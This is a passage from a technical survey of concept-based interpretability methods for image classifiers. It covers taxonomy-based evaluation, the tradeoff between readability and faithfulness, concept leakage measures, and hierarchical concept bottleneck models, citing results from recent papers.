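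Medical coding also shows why someone has to look at individual mistakes. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* grouped the ICD-9 codes chosen by three language models by their three-digit parents and counted them. "General symptoms" was among the ten most common categories for all three models but not in the hospital's own records. This is probably because models often code a symptom even when the note gives its cause, as *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes. Doing so breaks the coding rules, so the fault is in the model. But a cough and the pneumonia causing it are in different chapters of the ICD, so a score based on the taxonomy would treat this mistake like confusing pneumonia with a broken leg.

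### What confusion reveals about a model's concepts

These measures assume that a model's uncertainty reflects how it groups concepts, but uncertainty has other sources. A photograph may contain both a dog and a bicycle, and a classifier that splits its probability between them isn't treating them as similar. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge such cases but expect them to matter less over a whole data set. That expectation is reasonable for accidental combinations, but not for things that regularly appear together. Journalists often take photographs too, so a language model may split its probability between "journalist" and "photographer" even if it distinguishes the two occupations well.

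Uncertainty also depends on how confident the model is in general. Doubling all the raw scores that the classifier turns into probabilities leaves the order of the classes and every label unchanged, but a split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 becomes 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. The match for the shark photograph falls from 0.28 to 0.13. Dividing by the entropy at the finer level, as the 74% figure for "people" does, reduces the problem, but the share still falls from 29% to 21%. Comparisons between two models are therefore risky unless their probabilities are equally well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the models are right.

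A confident model provides little evidence about whether its decisions fit a taxonomy. If a classifier gives "whale" a probability of 0.99 and "shark" 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, so it hardly matters whether that entropy disappears one level up the taxonomy. Boggust and colleagues list this as a limitation. It becomes more serious as models improve, because a model that is always certain and correct could group whales with anything without the measure detecting it.

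The main limit is that the method uses only the model's outputs, so it can't show how the model computes them. A high match for "people" could come from a network that represents people as a group, or from one that represents five separate classes whose photographs happen to look alike.

Adding up probabilities can also make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that is sure it sees an anemone fish automatically gets a full score for "fish", although it might answer differently if asked for the more general group. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) tests models at different levels directly, with about a million multiple-choice questions on six taxonomies. Each question has four options from the same level. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images and text, chose the right plant species 55% of the time, but got the species and every group above it right only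 33% of the time. For manufactured objects, GPT-4o got the specific label right 86% of the time, but the label and every group above it only 28% of the time.

Requiring the whole path to be right is a demanding test. If a model answered each of six levels correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get only 53% of the paths right. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) uses a similar measure and acknowledges that it may be too strict. Still, the results show that a correct specific label doesn't guarantee correct general ones.

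Tan and colleagues then compared a smaller model's answers with its activations. They replaced each plant photograph with the species name, so the model no longer had to recognise the plant. Its language component still got only 64% of the paths right, but linear probes on its deeper layers recovered them almost perfectly. An analyst who saw only the answers would have underestimated how much of the taxonomy could be reconstructed from the activations. As with any probe, though, this doesn't show that the model uses the taxonomy's groups.

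## What a fixed human vocabulary costs in faithfulness

If a model doesn't use a taxonomy's groups, an explanation written in those groups will either be wrong about some inputs or need a long list of exceptions. Researchers often call this a tradeoff between readability and faithfulness. The claim becomes precise once someone fixes the vocabulary *V* and the largest number of concepts *k* that an explanation may use. There is then a best achievable faithfulness,

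$$F^*(V,k)=\max_{E\subseteq V,\;|E|\le k}F(E)$$

where *F(E)* is the faithfulness of the best explanation that uses only the concepts in *E*. This value can't fall when *V* gains a concept or *k* rises, because all the old explanations are still available.

Suppose a model puts elephants and mushrooms in group A, and canaries and lemons in group B. Everything in group A is grey and everything in group B is yellow. The table shows how well four explanations of group A predict the model's outputs:

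| Explanation of group A | Concepts used | Outputs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Elephants | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Elephants and mushrooms | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Grey things | 1 | 4 of 4 |

"Animals" is right about the elephant and the lemon but wrong about the mushroom and the canary. "Elephants" misses only the mushroom. Listing both members of group A is fully accurate, but no parent concept covers elephants and mushrooms without also covering canaries, so the taxonomy can't shorten the list. If group A had 500 kinds of grey thing, the list would need 500 entries instead of the single concept "grey".

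An explanation that uses only the taxonomy's categories therefore has to be long to be accurate. Here, the ordinary word "grey", which is outside the taxonomy, allows an explanation that is both short and accurate. But four examples aren't enough to show that the model uses colour. It might use brightness, in which case "grey" would be faithful to its outputs but not to its computation.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for short explanations of real classifiers' predictions by erasing named concepts from an activation. They search for sets of concepts that are enough to preserve the prediction when all the other named concepts are erased, and from which no concept can be dropped. For some ship photographs, "harbour" alone was enough, and a few short sets usually covered most of the photographs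 they were explaining. But erasing the named concepts leaves the rest of the activation in place, so "harbour" may be enough only in combination with something the vocabulary has no word for.

### Completeness

Completeness is how well a model's predictions can be recovered from a set of concepts. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures it by training a small network to turn the concept scores back into an activation. The rest of the original model then computes a label from that activation, and the completeness score depends on the accuracy of these labels.

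*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) simplifies the main part of the score for a single yes-or-no concept *c* and a model whose output *h(x)* is either +1 or −1:

$$S=\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell\in\{-1,+1\}}P(c=\ell)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c=\ell]\,\big|$$

Each item in group A counts as +1 and each item in group B as −1. The animals, an elephant (+1) and a canary (−1), average 0. The mushroom and the lemon also average 0, so "animal" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The grey items average +1 and the others −1, so "grey" scores 1.

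The completeness of a set of concepts can't be worked out by testing each concept separately. If the model grouped the elephant with the lemon and the canary with the mushroom, "animal" and "grey" would each score 0.5. An analyst who tested them one at a time would discard both, even though together they would predict every output.

A high score also doesn't show that the concepts mean anything. The small network is trained, and Kumar and Ahuja found that trained surrogates can do well on a meaningless explanation. Long concept lists make this problem worse. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) argues that if a network's activations have *d* dimensions and a flat boundary can separate the classes, a number of random concept vectors proportional to *d* will very probably keep them separable. In an ordinary bottleneck, several hundred random directions with sensible names could therefore look like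 a complete explanation. A model with a hierarchy of bottlenecks needs many more random concepts to keep the classes separable.

### Two methods that aim for both goals

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turned readability and faithfulness into settings that a user can adjust. Their method learns one function from a network's activations to concept scores and another from those scores to the network's outputs. It minimises

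$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{mimic}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$$

where the first term penalises differences from the network's outputs and the second penalises concept scores that disagree with human labels. For faithfulness, the user chooses whether to match the scores of all classes or only the top class. For readability, the concepts can be yes-or-no values taken from human labels, probabilities, or unrestricted numbers. The researchers assumed that people find yes-or-no values easiest to reason with.

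The explanation for a scene-recognition network used 16 concepts to tell indoor from outdoor scenes and 32 for finer distinctions. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's when the explanation had to match all the scores. A smaller distance means a more faithful explanation.

| Form of the concepts | Indoor or outdoor | 16 groups of scenes |
|---|---|---|
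| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 2.54 |
| Unrestricted numbers | 0.93 | 1.26 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that more readable explanations are less faithful. Unrestricted numbers came closest in both columns and for specific scenes such as "bedroom", where they scored 2.20 against 4.12 for yes-or-no values. But probabilities did worse than yes-or-no values on indoor and outdoor scenes, so the trend isn't consistent.

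The choice of goal also changed which concepts appeared. With yes-or-no values, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (which counted against it) and "pillow" when the explanation had to match all the scores, but "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan" when it had to match only the top class. Across all the settings, two explanations of the same class typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts. This is partly because the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for each form of value, so the lists of candidates differed. That can't explain the difference for "bedroom", since both explanations used yes-or-no values.

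*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a method that finds concepts in photographs instead of taking them from a list. It cuts 400 photographs of each class into segments using the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on outlines drawn by people. It then runs the segments through the classifier and groups those with similar activations. It represents each group with a subspace, a set of directions, instead of a single concept vector.

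Whatever part of the activation lies outside these subspaces is the leftover. In the layer before the output, the class score splits exactly into contributions:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w\cdot a_k+w\cdot a_\perp$$

where *w* holds the weights for the class, *a*ₖ is the part of the activation that belongs to concept *k*, and *a*⊥ is the leftover. In the earlier two-neuron example, "striped" contributed 5.2 of a zebra score of 8. The other 2.8, or 35%, would be the leftover. The sum is exact whatever the concepts are, so it reveals how much they leave out but doesn't make that amount small. The main results don't include a typical size for the leftover.

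In a study of readability, 41 people saw a photograph with one region highlighted and matched it to one of five groups of example segments. They were right 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with Ghorbani and colleagues' method, and 31.2% with MCD, which HU-MCD extends. Participants found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% for Ghorbani and colleagues' method and 50% for MCD.

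To test faithfulness, the researchers deleted concepts from 500 photographs in order of importance and measured how fast the classifier's accuracy fell. They also started from blank images and added the concepts back. HU-MCD did best at deletion and did at least about as well as MCD at insertion. These tests left out segments that fell mainly in the leftover, so they provide little evidence about what the concepts miss.

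HU-MCD was therefore more readable than the older methods and no less faithful, so those methods had not reached the best achievable combination of readability and faithfulness. One of its concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold frogs for photographs. A zoologist's vocabulary for frogs would probably not include hands.

### Concept leakage

In *UFO*, the yes-or-no values came from human labels, while the scores in the other two forms came from the network's activations. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may contain information besides the concept they are named after, perhaps even concepts that nobody labelled. Some of the apparent gain in faithfulness may therefore be concept leakage, in which the model uses this extra information in its decision.

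Suppose a concept bottleneck model classifies birds as crows, blackbirds or sparrows. Its score for "black wings" is 0.95 for crows, 0.85 for blackbirds and 0.05 for sparrows. The model uses the gap between the first two scores to distinguish crows from blackbirds, though a reader would take both scores to mean that the wings are fairly certain to be black. If a user sets a blackbird's score to 1 to confirm that its wings are black, the model may change its answer to "crow".

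This happens because bottleneck models often learn concepts and decisions together. The training objective rewards scores that match the concept labels, but also anything that improves the final answer. A soft score, which can take any value between 0 and 1, can roughly match its label and still carry extra information that helps the final answer. Rounding 0.95 and 0.85 to 1 removes the difference between the crow and the blackbird.

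Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written *I*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

$$\text{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\{0,\;I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)\}}{H(y)}$$

where *ĉ*ᵢ is the model's score, *c*ᵢ is the true value, *y* is the label and *H(y)* is the uncertainty about the label. In the bird example, knowing whether the wings are really black removes 58% of the uncertainty about the species, but the soft score removes all of it. The leakage is 0.42, and rounding brings it to 0. A second measure, interconcept leakage, does the same for information that one concept's score carries about another concept's score.

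Accuracy can't detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with weaker concept supervision. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, the model with stronger supervision stayed at 100% accuracy, but the other fell to about 33%. It had been relying on differences between scores that all rounded to the right answer. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

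Other tests look for leakage, which is information that shouldn't be in the predicted concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then checks whether the second predicts the label better. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels between training images, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrains the model. If the model can still identify the images, it must be using information other than the concept labels. The paper's own model passed, while a model that decides from continuous scores, without human concept labels, leaked strongly. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found on artificial data that the stability of their leakage estimates depended on the classifier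 used to make them.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for one that represents concepts as probability distributions, and 0.002 for a type called ECBM. The ECBM's score is so low because the model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

Missing concepts are a major cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five data sets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the bird photographs, a classifier given the true values of the remaining concepts could identify only about 84% of the birds, compared with 100% before the removal. A model that does better than 84% must be using information beyond those values. Leakage also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the decision layer could only add up weighted concepts but the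 task needed a more complicated rule.

Stronger supervision of the concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and too much can stop the model from learning the task. Rounding the scores and training the two stages separately prevents leakage. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of bottleneck model and found that soft scores leaked more than rounded ones, but models with rounded scores were often less accurate and harder to train. Adding the missing concepts avoids these drawbacks, but it makes the explanation longer and requires someone to know what the concepts are and have the resources to label them.

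### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a useful model needs a way to get the missing information. The paper supports this with a bird classifier that has only 22 named concepts. A version designed to avoid leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Another version had 500 extra unnamed values alongside the concepts and was trained to give the right answer once the named concepts were corrected. It was right 73.3% of the time, and the two versions predicted the concepts almost equally well.

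The two models also seemed to use the named concepts in similar ways. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both, close to the 4.5 shared by two leak-free models that started from different random values. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the second model should then count as less interpretable. One reason is that 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from the unnamed values or from how the model combines them with the concepts, and a list of the largest weights leaves that out. A partial explanation can still be useful if it includes a measure of how much is missing, such as HU-MCD's leftover.

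Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra values must contain the information that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information must stay in the part of the model that a user can correct. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy the second condition exactly and come as close as you like to the first, yet still perform much worse when a user corrects a concept. The decision layer learns to combine concept scores, including their typical errors, with the extra values. A correction changes the score but not the extra values, which can produce a combination that did not occur in training.

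They tested this on birds with 80 sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The models had learned to do well once all the concepts were correct, but in 91.2% of the sequences the error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a penalty for corrections that raise the error cut this to 51.4%. Most of the harm was small, and accuracy hardly changed. But a radiologist who corrects "bone spur" and leaves the other nine signs alone is making this kind of partial correction, and would reasonably expect it to help.

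### When a machine's variable matches a human concept

These measures detect extra information but don't define what it would take for a score to deserve its name. Marconato and colleagues give a causal definition. Imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one human concept in the input, such as the colour of a bird's wings or the length of its beak. The person turns the knobs and watches the machine's variables. A variable *M*ⱼ matches a concept *G* if it can be written as

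$$M_j=\mu_j(G,N_j)$$

where *N*ⱼ is independent random noise, and two conditions hold. As long as *G* stays fixed, turning the other knobs must not change *M*ⱼ. And when someone turns up *G*, *M*ⱼ must on average always rise or always fall.

The "black wings" score fails the first condition because it drops from 0.95 to 0.85 when the rest of the bird changes from crow to blackbird, even though the wings stay black. The second condition rules out a wing-length score that is high for medium wings and low for short and long ones. That score depends only on the wings, but a person reading it couldn't tell a short wing from a long one.

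Marconato and colleagues prove that a variable that matches its concept can't leak. If a score depends only on wing colour and noise, it can't improve predictions of anything unrelated to wing colour. They therefore disagree with researchers who blame leakage on soft scores as such, because a soft score that measured only how dark the wings are wouldn't leak.

The basic definition assumes that people can change each concept without affecting the others, which isn't true of a taxonomy because nobody can turn on "husky" while leaving "dog" off. An extended version groups dependent concepts into blocks and requires each block of machine variables to follow one block of human concepts. "Dog" and "husky" could then share a block, but a match between blocks doesn't establish which variable stands for the parent and which for the child.

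The definition also depends on the person. A doctor may have a concept of "intraepithelial" that a patient lacks, so a variable can match a concept for the doctor but not for the patient. The definition covers only what a variable represents, not whether the model's decision depends on that variable.

Attributes in a real photograph can't be varied directly, so applying the definition requires edited or artificial images. *CBM-Bench* includes a small test of this kind, using synthetic images of birds with one attribute swapped for another. It checks whether the model detects the new attribute and stops reporting the old one.

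### When the tradeoff is real

Parisini and colleagues recommend checking a vocabulary before building a bottleneck model, by training classifiers of increasing complexity on the true values of the concepts. The same check would work for explaining an existing model if the classifiers predicted that model's outputs instead of the correct labels. Using human labels for the concepts prevents leakage from affecting the result.

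If even the most flexible classifier often fails on new inputs, the vocabulary lacks something that the model uses. An analyst can examine the errors to look for a missing word. For the whale classifier, "aquatic mammal" would fail on sharks, and adding "grey", "large" and "sea" might fix most of the errors without any unfamiliar concept. In that case, the original explanation would have been unfaithful because its concepts were poorly chosen.

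If a flexible classifier succeeds but a short weighted list fails, the vocabulary is sufficient and the difficulty is in how the model combines the concepts. Some models may depend on hundreds of small cues. A short explanation of such a model leaves out most of them, unless someone finds a concept that summarises them.

The tradeoff is also real when the user can't change the vocabulary. A hospital that has to justify its decisions in ICD codes can't add a code for whatever pattern its model has found. It can choose between a model restricted to the codes, which may be less accurate, and an unrestricted model that the codes only partly explain.

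## Models built to decide through a concept hierarchy

If a hospital restricts a model to its codes, the codes become part of how the model decides, and nobody has to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. Four image classifiers from 2026 extend this approach to concept hierarchies. Their designers build the link between "whale" and "mammal" into the model or its training, rather than checking whether a finished network treats whales as mammals. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no such links, so it can predict "dog" for a photograph without predicting "animal".

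### Finding sub-concepts under broad labels

To save on concept labels, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start with broad ones only and let the model find the narrower concepts. They begin by training a concept embedding model, a kind of bottleneck model that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. For "contains vegetables", it computes one vector *c*⁺ for the case where vegetables are present and another, *c*⁻, for the case where they are absent. It then mixes the two according to the probability *p* that they are present:

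$$\hat c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

A linear layer predicts the class from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

These vectors can contain more detail than the labels. Onions and carrots may produce different vectors for "contains vegetables", although neither is labelled. A procedure called Concept Splitting looks for such differences by training a sparse autoencoder on the vectors from all the training photographs in which the model detected vegetables. Each feature the autoencoder learns becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the photographs that activate it become its positive examples. A second autoencoder does the same for photographs without vegetables.

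The researchers then train a hierarchical concept embedding model, or HiCEM, on the original labels and the discovered ones. It has two levels. The vector for "fruit is present" is a sum of the vectors for apples, pears and any other children, each weighted by its probability. The parent's own probability also comes from its children:

$$p=\tfrac12\big(p^{+}+1-p^{-}\big)$$

Here *p*⁺ is the probability of the most likely child that implies fruit, and *p*⁻ is the probability of the most likely child that rules it out. If apples have a probability of 0.9, pears have 0.2, and *p*⁻ is 0.3, the probability of fruit is ½ × (0.9 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.8.

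This design assumes that the list of children is complete. Suppose a photograph shows only plums, and the model has no concept for plums. If it correctly gives apples and pears a probability of 0, the probability of fruit can't exceed 0.5. Training the model to detect the fruit therefore pushes it to predict apples or pears that aren't there. A similar problem arises when a user corrects the model by confirming that a photograph contains apples. The model then marks fruit as present and sets every other kind of fruit to 0. This works for children that exclude each other, such as the digits 0 to 9, but it is wrong when the photograph also contains pears.

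Hill and colleagues tested the method on sums of handwritten digits, simple shapes, birds, other animals, ImageNet, and their own set of computer-generated kitchens. The HiCEM's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original concept embedding model's on all six datasets. On birds, it was right 74% of the time and the original 76%. An ordinary concept embedding model given the discovered concepts as a flat list reached 79%, so the improvement on birds came from the added concepts rather than the hierarchy.

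The researchers had held back a set of narrower human labels to check whether the sub-concepts made sense. Before training the HiCEM, they discarded every sub-concept that didn't match one of these labels reasonably well. If one photograph had one of the remaining sub-concepts and another didn't, the HiCEM scored the photograph that had it higher 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the data set. These figures cover only the matched sub-concepts, so they don't measure how often the autoencoder found something that people have no label for.

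ImageNet has no such labels, so CLIP named the sub-concepts and 20 people judged the names. They agreed 68% of the time that a sub-concept was the same as its parent or an example of it, compared with 4% for random words, but only 55% of the time that a photograph showed the sub-concept it was supposed to show, compared with 1% for random photographs.

### Following one path from the root

A HiCEM can detect several unrelated parent concepts in the same photograph. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) introduces HCEP, a method that allows only one path through the hierarchy, such as animal, mammal, cat. HCEP is a form of sparse coding, which rewrites CLIP's embedding of a photograph as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of concepts. With a flat dictionary, the sum for a photograph of a cat might include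 "vehicle". It might also consist of "cat" alone, which would fit the embedding well without explaining anything.

HCEP's dictionary therefore contains the step from each parent to each child instead of the child itself. In an invented example with three dimensions, "animal" is (4, 0, 0), "mammal" is (4, 2, 0) and "cat" is (4, 2, 1). The dictionary contains (4, 0, 0) for "animal", (0, 2, 0) for the step to "mammal" and (0, 0, 1) for the step to "cat". The three add up to the vector for "cat":

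$$\text{cat}=\text{animal}+(\text{mammal}-\text{animal})+(\text{cat}-\text{mammal})$$

The search starts with the concepts just below the root. At every later step, it considers only the children of the concept it chose last. After each choice, it recalculates the weights of all the concepts on the path and how much of the embedding is left over. It keeps several promising paths (up to 32 on ImageNet) in case an early choice was wrong, and finally selects the one with the least left over. A linear classifier predicts the class from the weights.

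Each class's vector is the average embedding of its training photographs, and each parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors. The hierarchy for ImageNet came from WordNet, and a language model wrote the one for CIFAR-100 from the list of classes.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the steps from parent to child were, on average, nearly orthogonal to the parent, as Park and colleagues had found in language models. But averaging alone can produce this result, as it did for the nonsense word lists. If a parent is the mean of its children, the steps to the children add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent average zero.

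The table compares HCEP with two flat methods on ImageNet. Precision is the share of the concepts a method lists for a photograph that are on the photograph's correct WordNet path, and recall is the share of that path that the method lists.

| Method | Accuracy, 12 photographs per class | Accuracy, full training set | Precision, full set | Recall, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCEP | 52.1% | 65.2% | 70.1% | 71.1% |
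| Flat sparse coding | 45.8% | 70.7% | 17.5% | 41.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 24.7% | 78.5% | 45.6% | 97.3% |

The hierarchy helped when there were few training photographs, but with the full set HCEP was less accurate than both flat methods. Its advantage in precision may also be smaller than it looks, because the comparison used explanations of up to 14 concepts and HCEP stops when it reaches a class. The bottleneck model found almost every concept on the path but had a precision of only 45.6%, which suggests that a typical path has six or seven concepts and that the model filled the remaining places with concepts outside it.

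Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy makes the explanations more faithful, but precision and recall measure agreement with WordNet, not with what CLIP computes. If all the weights are 1, the vectors on a path add up to the vector of the class at its end, so finding the best path amounts to finding the nearest class and looking up its ancestors. The explanation for every whale would then include "mammal" because WordNet lists whales under mammals, whether or not CLIP represents them that way. The real weights can differ from 1, so the search isn't quite this simple, but it can still reach "whale" only along WordNet's path.

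The steps can also be hard to interpret. The researchers had GPT-5 describe some of them by summarising the descriptions closest to each step in CLIP's embedding space. For the step from "bear" to "polar bear", it wrote "thick matte white fur blending with snow". One of the descriptions it summarised was "white cue ball", so the step may represent whiteness in general, which would make the summary more plausible than faithful.

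### Two levels of concepts and labels

People tend to name things at the basic level first, such as "dog" before "Tibetan mastiff". Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) imitate this in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* with HIL-CBM, a model that predicts both the basic label and the more specific one and gives separate reasons for each.

GPT-4 first sorts each data set's classes into broader categories: 61 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 70 for 200 bird species, and nine for the 365 kinds of place in a data set of scenes. For CIFAR-100, the researchers used the existing 20 superclasses. GPT-4 also lists visible features of the broad categories, while the features of the specific classes come from lists an earlier project made with GPT-3. The model uses these features as concepts, with one layer for the broad categories and another for the specific classes. Both layers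 take their input from the same pre-trained network. Training pushes each concept's score to match the similarity CLIP computes between the photograph and the concept's description. It also encourages the two layers to respond to the same region of the photograph, such as the area showing a dog.

Two classifiers then predict the labels, one from the general concepts and one from the specific concepts. The researchers first train them separately, then together, with a penalty for pairs of labels that don't belong together, such as "cat" and "golden retriever".

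The table shows the accuracy of the specific labels. The flat model is an earlier bottleneck model that also uses concepts from a language model.

| Data set | Flat model | HIL-CBM without links between levels | HIL-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Birds | 74.3% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Scenes | 43.7% | 45.4% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hierarchy, because giving the flat model as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy by only about 0.1 points on birds and ImageNet. The middle column supports this for ImageNet, where all the gain came from linking the levels. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain appeared before the levels were linked, so that part must have another cause.

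Fifty people rated explanations from HIL-CBM and the flat model for 35 ImageNet photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for helping them understand the classification, compared with 2.85 for the flat model, and 3.38 for accuracy, compared with 2.84. These ratings measure how plausible people found the explanations, not how faithful the explanations are to what the model computes.

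The paper gives an example of an explanation that people find natural, in which a model recognises a bird, detects its soft grey back and infers that it is probably a chickadee. HIL-CBM instead predicts the general label and the species in parallel. The species classifier never receives the label "bird", so the two predictions can contradict each other. On ImageNet, the specific label belonged to the model's own general label 84.4% of the time, up from 80.8% without the joint training.

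A user who notices that the general label is wrong can correct it and restrict the specific classifier to the classes in the right category. The general label then affects the specific one, but only because the user made the correction.

### Parents and children in hyperbolic space

A hierarchy can also be built into the space in which a model represents concepts. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. HyCoCLIP, a model trained on 20 million images paired with text, represents both in such a space. Its training pushes general concepts towards the centre and specific ones further out. Every concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and general concepts have wider cones. The cone for "animal" should contain "dog", and the cone for "dog" should contain photographs of dogs.

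Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn these cones into a bottleneck without retraining HyCoCLIP. Their model, HypCBM, takes a list of concepts that a language model wrote for each data set, and scores each one by how far inside its cone the photograph lies:

$$a=\max\Big(0,\ \eta-\frac{\varphi}{\omega}\Big)$$

where *φ* is the angle between the photograph and the cone's axis, *ω* is the angle between the axis and the cone's edge, and *η* is a setting that makes the test looser or stricter. Suppose *η* is 1.2 and the edge of the "animal" cone is 30° from its axis. A photograph at 24° scores 1.2 − 24/30 = 0.4. A photograph 15° from the axis of a "dog" cone whose edge is at 10° would get 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so its score is 0 and the concept is inactive. A linear classifier predicts the class from the scores.

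The cones helped most when the classifier could use only a few concepts. Limited to ten concepts on ImageNet, HypCBM was right 34.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% for a flat bottleneck model built on a version of CLIP trained on the same data. With no limit, the figures were 58.1% and 55.3%. A flat model built on the original CLIP, which had 20 times as much training data, reached 73.8%.

The cones also make a user's corrections apply to narrower concepts. Switching off "animal" switches off every concept inside its cone, so the user doesn't have to remove "dog" separately. In a simulation of users who removed concepts that were absent from misclassified photographs, HypCBM correctly classified 19% more of these photographs than the flat model did. Adding WordNet's links to the flat model made no measurable difference, because only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appear in WordNet.

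### Hierarchical consistency

Uyterlinde and colleagues also measured how often HypCBM reports a child without its parent, such as "school" without "building". Hierarchical consistency is one minus the share of active children whose parent is inactive:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{\text{active children with an inactive parent}}{\text{active children}}$$

If 100 child concepts are active across a set of photographs and 30 of them lack an active parent concept, the consistency is 1 − 30/100 = 0.70.

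A model that activates every concept for every photograph gets a perfect consistency score, so the researchers made the flat model activate as many concepts on average as HypCBM. The table gives the consistency of both models, measured on parent-child pairs that agree with WordNet. Lower values of *η* leave fewer concepts active.

| *η* | Scenes: flat model | Scenes: HypCBM | ImageNet: flat model | ImageNet: HypCBM |
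|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

HypCBM did better throughout, but at the strictest setting most of its active child concepts still had inactive parents. These results contradict the paper's claim that the scores are consistent "by construction". Consistency would be guaranteed if every child's cone lay completely inside its parent's, but HyCoCLIP's training only encourages this. For example, a photograph could be 8° from the axis of the "dog" cone, whose edge is at 10°, and 39° from the axis of the "animal" cone, whose edge is at 30°. With *η* at 1.2, "dog" would score 0.4 and "animal" would score 0.

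The cones were responsible for much of the improvement. When the researchers kept HyCoCLIP but scored concepts by ordinary similarity instead of with cones, consistency on the scenes at the loosest setting fell from 0.84 to 0.44. Hyperbolic space may not be essential, though. A version of CLIP with ordinary geometry, trained on more data and with an objective that rewards hierarchy, reached 0.80 on the same test and scored 0.82 on ImageNet, compared with 0.75 for HypCBM.

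HCEP is perfectly consistent because it can't reach a child concept without passing through the parent. Consistency measures only whether the photographs that activate the child also activate the parent, so it doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. For example, a model's "dog" score might respond to grass and its "animal" score to outdoor scenes. If all the grassy photographs were taken outdoors, "animal" would be active whenever "dog" was, and the consistency would be 1. Testing whether the names are accurate requires human labels, or photographs edited to remove the dog and keep the grass.

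### Training towards human similarity judgements

HCEP, HIL-CBM and HypCBM add concepts on top of an existing image encoder, the network that turns photographs into embeddings. Another approach is to retrain the encoder so that its embeddings arrange images more as people would. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) does this with a psychology task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people choose the starfish. Most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025).

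Psychologists had already collected millions of these choices, but for only a few thousand pictures. A large network trained directly on so few pictures would memorise them and lose other skills. The researchers therefore left a large vision model unchanged and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices, including how uncertain people were. They then grouped ImageNet photographs by the embeddings of this adapted model, the "teacher", and created millions of new triplets by taking two photographs from one group and one from another. They used the teacher to judge each triplet and trained other vision models, the "students", to match its judgements.

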